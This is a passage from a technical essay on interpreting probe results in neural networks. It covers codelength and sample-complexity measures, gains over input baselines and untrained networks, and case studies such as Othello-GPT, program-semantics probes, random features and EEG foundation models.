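*ε sample complexity* is the smallest number of training labels at which the expected loss is ε or less. In the worked example with 800 labels, let ε be 0.1 bits. For R, the surplus is 90 bits in the first block, 10 in the second and zero after that, for a total of 100 bits. The loss falls below ε between 100 and 200 training labels. For B, the surplus is already 90 + 80 + 100 + 40 = 310 bits, and the loss is still above ε after training on 400 labels. The report for B should therefore give a surplus of "more than 310 bits" and an ε sample complexity of "more than 400 labels".

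The main advantage of both new measures is that they show when the data are insufficient. With 461 labels in the ELMo experiment, ordinary codelength ranks the layers even though no probe has come close to a useful loss, while the new measures give only lower bounds for all three layers.

However, the ranking now depends on ε. In the example with secret bits, the noisy copy meets a target of 0.5 bits immediately, while the raw string needs about 100 labels. With a target of 0.1 bits, the raw string still needs about 100 labels, but the noisy copy never reaches it. If ε is below the lowest achievable loss, both measures are infinite. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting ε to the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw input with the full dataset. The input baseline then sets the target, and the measures show how much more easily a probe on R can reach it. A fixed target makes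 sense if the application requires a certain level of performance. Otherwise, the full learning curves for B and R are more informative than any single number taken from them.

### The prior, the algorithm and the scale of the features

Codelength also depends on choices unrelated to the information in R. The variational code needs a prior, and weights that are unlikely under the prior take more bits to encode. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the description length of a function as the fewest bits needed to encode parameters that compute it, so changing the prior can change which functions count as simple. Grünwald and Roos call the general form of such a preference a *luckiness function*, because the code is short if the data happen to suit the favoured parameters.

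Description length also depends on the scale of the features, for a related reason. Suppose a weight must be 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and takes 3.3 bits to encode under the normal prior from the earlier example. If someone divides the feature by 10, the weight must be 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and takes 72 bits. The probe's predictions and the V-information of an unrestricted linear family stay the same. A prior that adapts to the size of the weights would reduce the problem.

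The online code has no explicit prior, but the scale of the features can still affect how quickly the probe learns. With plain gradient descent, dividing a feature by 10 makes the updates to its weight 10 times smaller, and the same change in the weight then changes the prediction 10 times less, so the probe learns from that feature 100 times more slowly at first. The layers of a network can have activations of very different sizes, so a comparison between layers, or between R and B, may partly measure how well the learning rate suits each one. Standardising the features and tuning the learning rate separately for each input would make the comparison fairer.

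Donoway and colleagues consider the dependence on the training algorithm desirable, because algorithms differ in how efficiently they learn from data. They note that an aggressive learning rate may lower the final loss but lengthen the code, because the early predictions are worse. They recommend keeping the algorithm fixed when comparing codelengths, and either using the same order of examples or averaging over several orders. Voita and Titov tested stability across different probe sizes and random seeds, but not with rescaled features or much smaller datasets.

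### Recent uses

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, used the online code to evaluate explanations instead of hidden states. These explanations score each input word by how much it influenced the answer. Sun and colleagues trained a probe on the five highest scores to predict whether the model had answered from a supplied text or from what it learned in training. They reported the codelength per example and the normalised mutual information, which is the share of the uncertainty about the model's choice that the scores remove. They included codelength because mutual information doesn't penalise complexity and is prone to overfitting.

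When the supplied text contradicted what the model had learned, the best method typically removed about a fifth of the uncertainty, while two widely used methods removed about 9%. Codelength and mutual information showed similar trends, so codelength supported the conclusion but didn't change it.

*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applied the online code to frozen representations from Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. The probe was updated continuously, with older examples mixed into each new batch, instead of being retrained from scratch on all earlier data. This takes less compute, but it makes the codelength depend on how well the probe retains what it has learned.

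As a control, the study replaced the true labels with uniformly random ones and expected a codelength at or above that of the uniform code. Each example gets its own random label, unlike in Hewitt and Liang's control task, so earlier labels don't help predict later ones and no probe can compress them on average. A code clearly shorter than the uniform code would reveal an error in the procedure, such as labels leaking into the training data, but a code of the expected length can't show how easily the probe memorises.

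## What happens when the input fully determines the target?

The input fully determines many of the properties that researchers probe for. The moves of a board game determine the position of every piece, a program and its starting data determine the program's state at every step, and two numbers determine their sum. Such a property Y is a *determined target*, meaning that it is a function of the input X, so H(Y|X) = 0. Sentiment labels from human readers are not determined targets, because two people can read the same review and disagree.

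Determined targets are especially common in research on *world models*, which are a network's internal representations of the situation its input describes. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) defines a world model as a set of possible states and a mapping from each input to one of them, so under that definition the state is always a determined target.

When the input X fully determines the target Y, H(Y|X) = 0, so I(X;Y) = H(Y). An ideal predictor with the full input is always right, so raw probe scores are easier to judge because the maximum is known in advance. But Shannon information is useless for comparing networks, because every layer that preserves the input carries the same H(Y) bits about the target, whatever the network has learned.

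Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define a world model as *learned* only if no function from a comparably simple family can compute it from the raw input. Without this condition, they argue, a successful readout may reflect the data rather than the network. One of their examples is a network that receives repeated measurements of a single quantity in a system with n dimensions. By a theorem of Floris Takens, concatenating 2n + 1 successive measurements usually produces a smoothly deformed copy of the system's full state, so finding such a copy inside the network would not show that the network had learned it.

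### Two bits and one computed unit

A small example shows what a gain measures when the Shannon ceiling doesn't limit it. The input is two independent fair bits, x₁ and x₂, and the probe is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. One layer of the network contains copies of x₁ and x₂ and one computed unit, x₁ AND x₂, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. The targets are x₁, x₁ AND x₂, and x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 only if the bits differ.

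| x₁ | x₂ | AND | XOR | x₁ + x₂ − 2·AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probe can predict x₁ from the input by putting a large weight on that bit, which brings the log loss arbitrarily close to zero. It can also predict AND, because x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5 only if both bits are 1. The usable information therefore equals the full entropy of each target, which is 1 bit for x₁ and 0.811 bits for AND.

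The probe minimizes its expected log loss on XOR by predicting 50% for every input, even though the two bits determine XOR completely. It makes this prediction when all its weights are zero. At that point, the slope of the expected loss with respect to the weight on x₁ is proportional to E[(0.5 − Y) · x₁] = 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and the slopes for the weight on x₂ and the constant are also zero. The log loss of a logistic regression is convex, so a point where every slope is zero is the global minimum.

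From the layer, the probe can read all three targets, because XOR = x₁ + x₂ − 2·AND.

| Target | Usable bits, input | Usable bits, layer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (copied) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND (computed by a unit) | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0 |
| XOR (computed by no unit) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The gain is zero for AND, which the network computed, and as large as possible for XOR, which no unit computes. The gain correctly measures ease of reading, because the AND unit supplies the one nonlinear term that XOR needs and the probe adds the linear terms. It is misleading only when used to judge which function the network computes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition would likewise count XOR as learned in this layer and AND as not learned.

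More probes wouldn't show whether the layer has an AND, OR or XOR unit. Every yes-or-no function of two bits is a weighted sum of x₁, x₂, AND and a constant, so a logistic probe can read all 16 such functions from the layer with the AND unit. The same is true if an OR or XOR unit replaces the AND unit. A logistic probe could already read 14 of the 16 from the input, all except XOR and its negation. All three layers therefore have identical gains in V-information on every possible target.

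XOR is addition modulo 2, and the result extends to larger moduli. Suppose the input is two independent random numbers from 0 to n − 1, each in a one-hot code, and the target is their sum modulo n. Neither number alone carries information about the sum, so the slopes are again zero and a logistic probe gets 0 bits from the input.

### Six cases

The next table shows five measures for variations on the example. In the nearly constant case, the target equals x₁ XOR x₂ if eight other random bits are all 1, and is 0 otherwise. In the last case, the baseline contains only x₁, and the layer just copies both bits. Accuracy gains are in percentage points, codelength gains are in bits for 1,000 labels, and the other gains are in bits per label.

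| Case | Target and layer | Shannon gain | Accuracy gain | V-information gain | Conditional gain | Codelength gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the input | x₁, copied | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Easy for the probe | AND, with an AND unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Hard for the probe, computed | XOR, with an XOR unit | 0 | 50 | 1 | 1 | nearly 1,000 |
| Hard for the probe, not computed | XOR, with copies only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
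| Nearly constant | Rare XOR, with a unit for it | 0 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.004 | under 4 |
| Baseline has part of the input | AND, with copies only | 0.5 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 500 |

The Shannon gain is positive only in the last row, where the network computed nothing. The other four measures separate a computed XOR from an uncomputed one. If R is a weighted sum of the inputs, any linear probe on R is also a linear probe on X, so if the true gain over the full input is positive, the layer must contain something nonlinear. But none of the measures reliably separates copied, easy and uncomputed targets. The raw scores help identify the uncomputed XOR, which has 0 usable bits in both X and R, but they are the same for a copied bit and a computed AND.

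The accuracy gain depends on how the linear baseline is fitted. On XOR, a logistic probe trained on the input with log loss has 50% accuracy, but a linear rule chosen for accuracy could compute OR and be right in three cases out of four. The accuracy gain would then be 25 points instead of 50, with no change in the network.

The conditional gain equals the plain gain in every row because each layer kept everything in its baseline. If the layer had kept only the AND unit, the plain gain would be −0.689 bits for x₁ and 0.311 bits for XOR, but the conditional gains would still be 0 and 1 bit.

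Codelength is the only measure that the AND unit could change, but whether it rises or falls depends on the learner. A learner that starts by giving equal probability to every labelling a weighted sum can produce needs log₂ 14 = 3.8 bits to learn AND from the input. It needs log₂ 16 = 4 bits to learn AND from the layer, because the layer allows two more labellings. A learner that prefers small weights may get a shorter code from the layer instead, because the unit increases the largest possible distance between the decision boundary and the nearest example from 0.35 to 0.61.

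The main problem with the nearly constant target is that the gain is small. The layer supplies everything the probe couldn't get from the input, so the gain is 100% of the headroom above the probe's own input score. But only one example in 256 depends on the XOR, so a test set of 10,000 contains about 39 such examples, and a few errors on the others could hide the gain.

### The Othello board

The best-known probing target that the input fully determines is the board in the game Othello. Black and white take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 grid. Each move must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the enclosed discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only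 the list of squares played, and its top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes, the moves and the fixed rules determine a unique board at every step.

Some parts of this target are much easier to predict from the moves than others. Whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, as Li and colleagues point out. Who placed the disc depends on whether the move was odd- or even-numbered, except in games where a player had to pass. The disc's current colour also depends on every later move that flipped it. A weighted sum of the moves can't compute this colour, although a short program can.

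Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes made errors on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% to 28.9% on an untrained network. MLP probes reached an error rate of 1.7%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suspicion this raised, that the probe rather than the model may have computed the board. That explanation is less likely because the same kind of MLP probe had error rates of about 26% on the untrained network. If the probe had computed the board by itself from a scrambled record of the moves, it should have done better on the untrained network too.

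In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the problem lay in the labels. When they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda explains that this encoding suits a model that plays both black's moves and white's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) adds that the rules for legal moves only require knowing which discs are one's own.

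The two sets of labels are related by XOR. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. A layer can therefore make both the relative colour and the player's turn readable to a linear probe without making the absolute colour readable. This is consistent with the 75.0% that Nanda and colleagues measured for the linear black-and-white probe. Slightly under half of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours at random would score roughly 73%.

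These scores don't measure how much of the board can be predicted from simpler facts about the moves. Garg computed a baseline from features that record the square's position, the move number, whether anyone has played on the square and, if so, which player and how long ago. These features describe the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

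| Labels | Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Garg | Floor without flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 79.6 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 80 |
| Black, white, empty | MLP | 98.3 | 98.7 | 89.2 | 80 |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | – | 99.6 | 98.6 | 81 |

The linear black-and-white probe scores about 6 points below the disc-placement baseline, so its score is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. The same probe scores about 12 points above the 62% baseline that uses only the square's position and the move number, so the sign of its gain depends on the choice of baseline.

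With relative labels, the linear probe recovers 92% of the headroom, all of which depends on flips. Garg's MLP probe on absolute colours recovers only 45%, but Garg trained it on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work. If the two test sets are comparable, Li and colleagues' published accuracy of 98.3% would be about nine tenths of the headroom.

Garg also used linear probes to measure the conditional gain over disc placement, which was −0.001 for absolute colours and 0.180 for relative ones. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other. The baseline included the move number, so the joint probe usually had access to both the turn and the relative colour, but being linear, it couldn't combine them. A network could therefore have computed every flip even if the conditional gain is zero.

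When a baseline has only part of the input, a probe can gain over it just because the model has gathered the rest. Nanda and colleagues' probe recognised empty squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention layer and 98.9% after it. Before that layer, the vector at the current position contains only the latest move. Attention then brings in the earlier ones. Subtracting the embedding layer's score would give a gain of 22 points for collecting moves that were already in the input.

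### What Othello-GPT's neurons compute

Othello-GPT also has real counterparts to the AND unit. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen et al., 2025) fitted small decision trees that predict each neuron's activity from the board state. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance. Each tree can be written as an OR of several ANDs. A typical AND is "C0 is blank, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", a diagonal pattern that makes a move legal.

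A probe gain could easily miss this computation. If an earlier layer provides the three facts as clean zeros and ones, their sum exceeds 2.5 only when all three are true. A linear probe can then read the pattern before any neuron has computed it, and the gain from one layer to the next is zero. But a linear probe can't always read an OR of two such patterns. For example, (a AND b) OR (c AND d) is true for 1100 and 0011 and false for 1010 and 0101. Added position by position, each pair gives 1111, so no weighted sum can put both inputs in the first pair above a threshold and both in the second below it. A probe for whether a move is legal, which may depend on several lines of discs, could therefore show a gain where a probe for a single line shows none.

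The neurons do affect the predictions. Singh and colleagues switched off those that responded to a particular pattern and checked how often the probability of the corresponding move fell below 1% of its original value. Outside the central 4 × 4 squares, this happened in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.76% where a different pattern did. Most of the probability usually remained, which suggests that other mechanisms contribute.

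Interventions on the board representation had larger effects. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the probe's direction to the network's activations, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left alone. But the board representation doesn't fully explain the predictions. From about the middle of the game onwards, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits may suffice when few squares are left.

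Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiments to seven language models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples. However, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite work by Vafa and colleagues in which an Othello-GPT trained on championship games sometimes accepted a move after one sequence and rejected it after another that led to the same board. Cao and colleagues conclude that near-perfect decoding and legal predictions are possible even if a model mostly memorises sequence statistics.

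Cao and colleagues also probed for whether a move breaks the rules, which the input also fully determines. Their linear probes separated legal from illegal moves accurately but did worst on moves to occupied squares. An unsupervised detector, which measures how far the activations move between turns, had an AUC of about 0.60 for these moves and 0.76 for moves that enclose no discs. Moves to occupied squares are easier for a simple program to detect, since it only has to check whether the square is one of the four central ones or already in the move list. So how easily a program can compute a target from the input is a poor guide to how easily a probe can read it from the network. Cao and colleagues didn't report an input baseline, but one might well have beaten the probe on occupied squares.

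### An exact limit for methods that ignore order

Researchers can sometimes calculate the best possible score for a restricted baseline instead of training one. A small experiment with the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B did this for a login system with six states. Three failed attempts lock the account, logging out resets the count, and breaking a rule leads to a permanent error state. The model read about 4,000 event transcripts that never mentioned the current state but always determined it. A linear probe on the model's activations identified the state 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a classifier on the text.

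The more informative test used only cases in which the same events could lead to different states depending on their order, such as "login, logout" and "logout, login". No method that only counts events can exceed 60.4% on these cases, however much data it has. The probe scored 80.8%, about halfway from that limit to a perfect score. A trained text classifier scored only 53%, which could reflect poor training, but the 60.4% limit doesn't depend on how a baseline is trained. The probe's gain over that limit therefore shows that its predictions depend on order, although a stronger text model could also use order.

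The probe failed at counting. When the same events could mean either two failures or a locked account, it chose correctly 50.8% of the time, and no layer did meaningfully better. Two probes trained on separate halves of the data agreed on only 34% of the original probe's mistakes, so the mistakes don't seem to reflect a consistent but wrong count in the activations. The result only shows that a linear probe can't read the count, since the transcript determines the count and the activations almost surely preserve the transcript. Either the model didn't compute the count, as with the XOR, or it computed the count in a form no linear probe can use.

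### Programs with altered meanings

Changing the target while keeping the activations can check whether a probe has learned the task by itself. Jin and Rinard (2023) did this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, using a 350-million-parameter transformer they trained to write short programs that move a robot around a grid. Each training example contained five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a program that turns each starting grid into its final grid. The model never saw the grids in between, but by the end of training it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

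Jin and Rinard trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position and whether it faced an obstacle after each instruction that the model wrote. The starting grid and the instructions determine all three. A probe could therefore succeed even if the activations held only a list of instructions, provided that the probe learned to execute them. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the instructions new meanings, recalculated the robot's path and trained new probes on the same activations. One version swapped left and right turns, and the other reassigned all five instructions, so that "move", for example, meant "turn left". If the activations held only a list of instructions, probes should score equally well on the original and both new versions. The scores below are geometric means of the three accuracies, in per cent.

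| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| MLP, one layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| MLP, two layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

This design suits determined targets because the target's conditional entropy given the input is zero under all three sets of meanings, so the differences can't come from information missing from the input. Hewitt and Liang's random labels would not have worked, because they would also destroy the regular link between instructions and states that a probe might learn to exploit.

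Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations represent the original meanings and not just the program's text. The swapped turns are better evidence for this than the version with five new meanings. Except where obstacles interfere, swapping the turns only mirrors the robot's path, so the altered task should be about as hard as the original. The version with five new meanings is probably harder for any probe, because two of the original instructions only pick up or put down markers, which doesn't affect the three probed properties, whereas after the reassignment every instruction can turn or move the robot. Part of the larger drop may therefore come from the harder task and not from the activations.

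That leaves a difference of 5.9 points for the linear probe and 1.7 for the strongest MLP. The difference shrinks as the probe becomes more flexible, as expected if the stronger probe can convert one set of states into the other or execute the instructions itself. The raw score of 82.3% is thus much weaker evidence about the model than it seems. As further support, the linear probe's difference grew along with the model's ability to write correct programs (R² = 0.87 over the second half of training). Early on, when the model kept repeating a few programs, the probes sometimes scored well, but they did equally well with the swapped meanings.

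Jin and Rinard also probed for states that the program had not yet reached. The prompt determines these states too, because the model always generated its most probable next instruction. Two steps ahead, the strongest probe scored 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for a baseline that used the true current state as its prediction. One step ahead, the same probe scored 79.2% and the baseline 83.9%. The baseline was given the true current state, which the probe identified only 82.3% of the time, so the probe's small lead at two steps suggests that the activations reflect instructions the model has yet to write.

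## How large a gain does an untrained network show?

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture shows how much of a probe's gain depends on training, and that share varies widely with the target. Probes for the Othello board gained very little from Li and colleagues' untrained network. In other studies, untrained networks show most or all of the gain that trained ones do.

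### Why random layers help a probe

A logistic probe gets 0 bits about XOR from two input bits, and the previous section showed that one AND unit raises this to 1 bit. A unit with random weights can do the same. Suppose that a random draw produces the unit

h = max(0, 0.3 + 0.7x₁ − 1.2x₂).

For the inputs 00, 10, 01 and 11, h is 0.3, 1.0, 0 and 0. A probe that sees x₁, x₂ and h can then compute, up to rounding,

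XOR = 2.86h − x₁ + 1.86x₂ − 0.86.

The gain over the input is 1 bit, the largest possible, even though the unit is untrained. Most other draws would work too, since the sum inside the brackets only has to be positive for some of the four inputs and negative for others. The cut-off at zero then adds a nonlinear term that the probe can use.

The outputs of many such units are called *random features*. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* restates a classical result about them. If the target is a smooth enough function of the input, a wide enough layer of random features almost certainly lets a linear probe predict it as accurately as one likes. A sufficient number of features is

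d = k K² C² / (ε δ),

where k is the number of targets, K is the largest size a feature can have, C measures how complicated the targets are for this type of feature, ε is the acceptable squared error, and δ is the acceptable risk of an unlucky draw. With one target, K = 1, C = 2, and ε and δ both 0.05, 1,600 features are enough. The proof writes each target as a weighted average over all possible random features. A layer with d features samples from that average, so the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

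The result shows only that a good linear readout exists. A probe still needs enough labels to find it, and for some targets C is so large that no practical width would be enough. That may be why random weights helped so little with Othello, where a disc's colour depends on a long chain of flips.

### Reverse predictivity

The same paper tested the prediction in a simulation. Each input began as two random numbers, which a fixed random map turned into 256 cosines. A small network of adjustable width processed the cosines, and linear probes estimated the two numbers from its activations. With random weights, the probes' R² was close to 1 by a width of about 100, as high as for a network trained to output the numbers. But the cosines are also random features, so a probe on them would probably have done well too. The simulation therefore shows that probes can score as high on an untrained network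 as on a trained one, but not that they score higher on the untrained network than on its input.

To separate the two networks, the paper uses *reverse predictivity*, which predicts the representation from the targets instead of the other way round:

reverse R² = 1 − (variance of R that the best linear function of the targets leaves unexplained) / (total variance of R).

Suppose a representation has 100 uncorrelated numbers, each with variance 1, and the first two are the targets. A probe recovers the targets perfectly, so the ordinary (forward) R² is 1. But the targets account for only 2% of the representation's variance, so the reverse R² is 0.02.

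In the simulation at width 1,024, all networks had a forward R² of 1.00. The reverse R² was about 0.2 with random weights, 0.79 after ordinary training, and 0.996 after training with a strong penalty on large weights. Reading a number from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so the penalty favors networks in which the targets account for more of the variance. Reverse R² therefore measures how prominent a property is in a representation, which a probe's accuracy doesn't measure.

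### Pretrained and random vision models

The paper then probed image models for the positions of four people and two animals in drawn scenes. The table compares three sizes of the DINOv3 vision transformer and the older convolutional network ResNet-50 with randomly initialised copies of each.

| Model | Numbers per image | Forward R², pretrained | Forward R², random | Reverse R², pretrained | Reverse R², random |
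|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 384 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| DINOv3-B | 768 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| DINOv3-L | 1,024 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

As random-feature theory predicts, the untrained DINOv3 models do better as they get wider, and the advantage of training shrinks from 0.41 to 0.17. DINOv3-L also has more layers than the other two, so width may not be the only cause. The untrained ResNet-50 does slightly better than the trained one, but the paper leaves this model out of its main counts because the model's normalisation statistics were never calibrated.

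A linear probe on the images, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, reaches an R² of 0.995, so every model in the table has a negative gain over its input. Training still made the positions easier to read than they are in a random network. The pixel probe takes 3,072 input values, which may explain part of its lead.

The measured gain also depends on the probe's penalty on large weights. When the paper used the same penalty for every probe, DINOv3-B scored 0.88 and its random copy 0.33, a difference of 0.55. Choosing the penalty separately for each by cross-validation reduced the difference to 0.25, so more than half of the apparent effect of training came from the fixed penalty. The random networks' activations have 14 to 29 times less variance than those of the pretrained networks, so a probe needs larger weights to read them, and a fixed penalty puts it at a disadvantage.

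A representation can match or exceed a trained network's reverse predictivity without any learning. Raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.17, the same as DINOv3-L. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, the pretrained DINOv3-B has a higher forward R² than its random copy (0.42 against 0.16) but a much lower reverse R² (0.09 against 0.61). In such plain images, properties like position account for much of the pixel variance, and a random network that stays close to its input keeps that variance. The paper therefore treats a high reverse R² as necessary but not sufficient for its strict notion of a linear world model.

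### ELMo with random upper layers

Voita and Titov made a partly untrained version of ELMo by keeping the trained word embeddings and replacing all the weights above them with random orthonormal matrices. The table gives online codelengths in kbits for the embeddings and for the first layer above them, with random and trained weights. The last three columns give the random layer's improvement over the embeddings as a fraction of the trained layer's improvement, on three scales. The compression ratio is the length of the uniform code divided by the online codelength.

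| Target | Embeddings | Random layer | Trained layer | Share, bits | Share, compression ratio | Share, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 | 62% | 41% | 68% |
| Dependency label | 175 | 106 | 74 | 68% | 48% | 72% |
| Relation between two words | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 | 58% | 43% | 69% |
| Named entities | 40 | 35 | 27 | 38% | 30% | 44% |
| Type of phrase (constituents) | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 12% | 6% | 16% |

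Voita and Titov conclude that the random model gains less than half as much from context as the trained one, which is true for every target in the table if the gain is measured by compression ratio. In bits, however, the random layer saves more than half as much as the trained layer for three of the five targets. For part of speech, one of the three, it saves 462 − 294 = 168 kbits, and the trained layer saves 270 kbits.

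The scales disagree because the compression ratio depends on the reciprocal of the codelength. A saved kilobit raises the ratio more when the code is already short, so the later savings, which only the trained layer achieves, count for more. A little algebra gives

share in compression ratio = share in bits × (trained codelength / random codelength).

For part of speech, this is 62% × 192/294 = 41%. Since the trained code is shorter, the random layer always looks worse by the ratio than in bits. Bits are the better choice here because the codelength gain is measured in bits, and a saved bit counts the same wherever it occurs.

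The random layer's share of the saved bits also depends on the type of code. With the variational code, the share is 77% for part of speech and 53% for constituents, compared with only 12% for constituents with the online code. The random layer clearly helps with part of speech, but its contribution to constituents is uncertain.

Much of the random layer's gain probably arises because the baseline contains only the word itself. Random recurrent layers still mix in information from neighbouring words, which resolves many ambiguous cases in part-of-speech tagging. Adding a second random layer changed almost nothing, whereas ELMo's trained layers differed from each other on every target.

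### XORs that nobody asked for

Linear probes can also recover some surprising functions from the activations of trained language models. A 2024 experiment gave LLaMA-2-13B statements about the locations of cities, along with negated versions of them. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". A linear probe on the activations at the final full stop detected, almost without error, whether the speaker was Alice or the statement was negated, but not both. This is the XOR of two unrelated features, and it has no obvious use in predicting text. Probes also recovered the XOR of whether a text contained "true" rather than "false" and whether it contained "banana" rather than "shed".

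The gain over the two features alone is as large as it can be for a linear probe. To test whether any large network would show this gain, the experimenter shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which keeps their overall distribution but destroys what the model learned. The near-perfect XOR scores disappeared, so high dimension and random weights didn't seem to explain them. But another participant in the discussion passed artificial binary features through ten random layers with skip connections and could read XORs from the result, provided the input stored each feature redundantly. Random weights can therefore make XORs readable under conditions that the shuffled model apparently didn't meet.

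The effect may also be weaker in other models. In a partial replication on a different model, probes recovered the two original features with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%. A linear rule that computes OR can reach 75% accuracy on XOR.

One explanation from the discussion is interference: if two features share attention heads or neurons, the model writes each slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can detect the difference. Another is that the model has many useful features that correlate weakly with combinations of the two, and the probe adds them up. A third is that early layers compute many combinations in advance because later layers may use any of them.

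*Compressed Computation* (2025) supports a version of the first explanation with a small network trained to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, only a few of which are active at once. Each neuron responds to a dense mixture of inputs, and different weighted sums of the same neurons approximate AND, XOR or any other function of a pair. The pattern was similar when the first layer was frozen at random values and only the readout was trained. So XOR can become readable as a by-product of training a network to compute something else, or without any training of its first layer.

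In this network, reading XOR takes twice as much total weight as reading one of the original features, so a probe with a penalty on large weights will usually favour the original feature. This fits the LLaMA experiment, where the directions with the most variance showed negation and the speaker, and XOR appeared only from about the sixth direction.

The number of XORs a model can make readable is also limited. Forster's theorem implies that a representation needs at least 2^(n/2) dimensions for linear probes to perfectly read the XOR of every subset of n features. LLaMA-2-13B's representations have 5,120 dimensions, so n can be at most 24.

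### Brain-recording models and their twins

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) compared six pretrained models with both an input baseline and an untrained twin. The models process EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Five are public and the sixth is the researchers' own. The input baseline is a linear probe on band power, the strength of the signal in five frequency ranges. The tasks included identifying the stage of sleep, scored by balanced accuracy, and detecting the P300, a brain response to a rare stimulus, scored by AUC.

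| | Sleep, pretrained | Sleep, untrained twin | P300, pretrained | P300, untrained twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.596 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.703 |
| LaBraM | 0.527 | 0.479 | 0.742 | 0.684 |
| EEGPT | 0.552 | 0.584 | 0.588 | 0.641 |
| LUNA | 0.568 | 0.593 | 0.615 | 0.568 |
| LuMamba | 0.565 | 0.601 | 0.628 | 0.581 |
| Researchers' own | 0.366 | 0.360 | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Band power | 0.511–0.520 | | 0.589–0.594 | |

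On sleep, five of the six pretrained models beat band power, but three of those five did worse than their untrained twins. Without the twins, the sleep results would have looked like a success for pretraining. On the P300, pretraining helped five of the six models, but often only a little. The researchers' own model beat band power by about 0.20, compared with about 0.17 for its untrained twin. On emotion recognition and imagined movement, band power beat every pretrained model.

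Comparing a model with its untrained twin can also explain differences between layers. In the researchers' own model, a probe for imagined movement scored 0.202 higher at its best layer than at the output. The untrained twin showed a drop of 0.183, so most of the drop comes from the architecture and is not evidence that the model computes something useful early on and later loses it.

A single untrained twin is a noisy reference. Jeon and colleagues compared pairs of random draws of the same architecture in 18 cases, and the scores differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. Several differences in the table are about that small. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends drawing many random networks instead. If b of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1). Twenty networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05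 if the trained network beats them all.

### Subtracting the twin's gain

If both an input baseline and an untrained twin are available, it seems natural to calculate a gain for each network and subtract one from the other. Write R_T for the trained representation and R_U for the untrained one. Then

[Perf(R_T) − Perf(B)] − [Perf(R_U) − Perf(B)] = Perf(R_T) − Perf(R_U).

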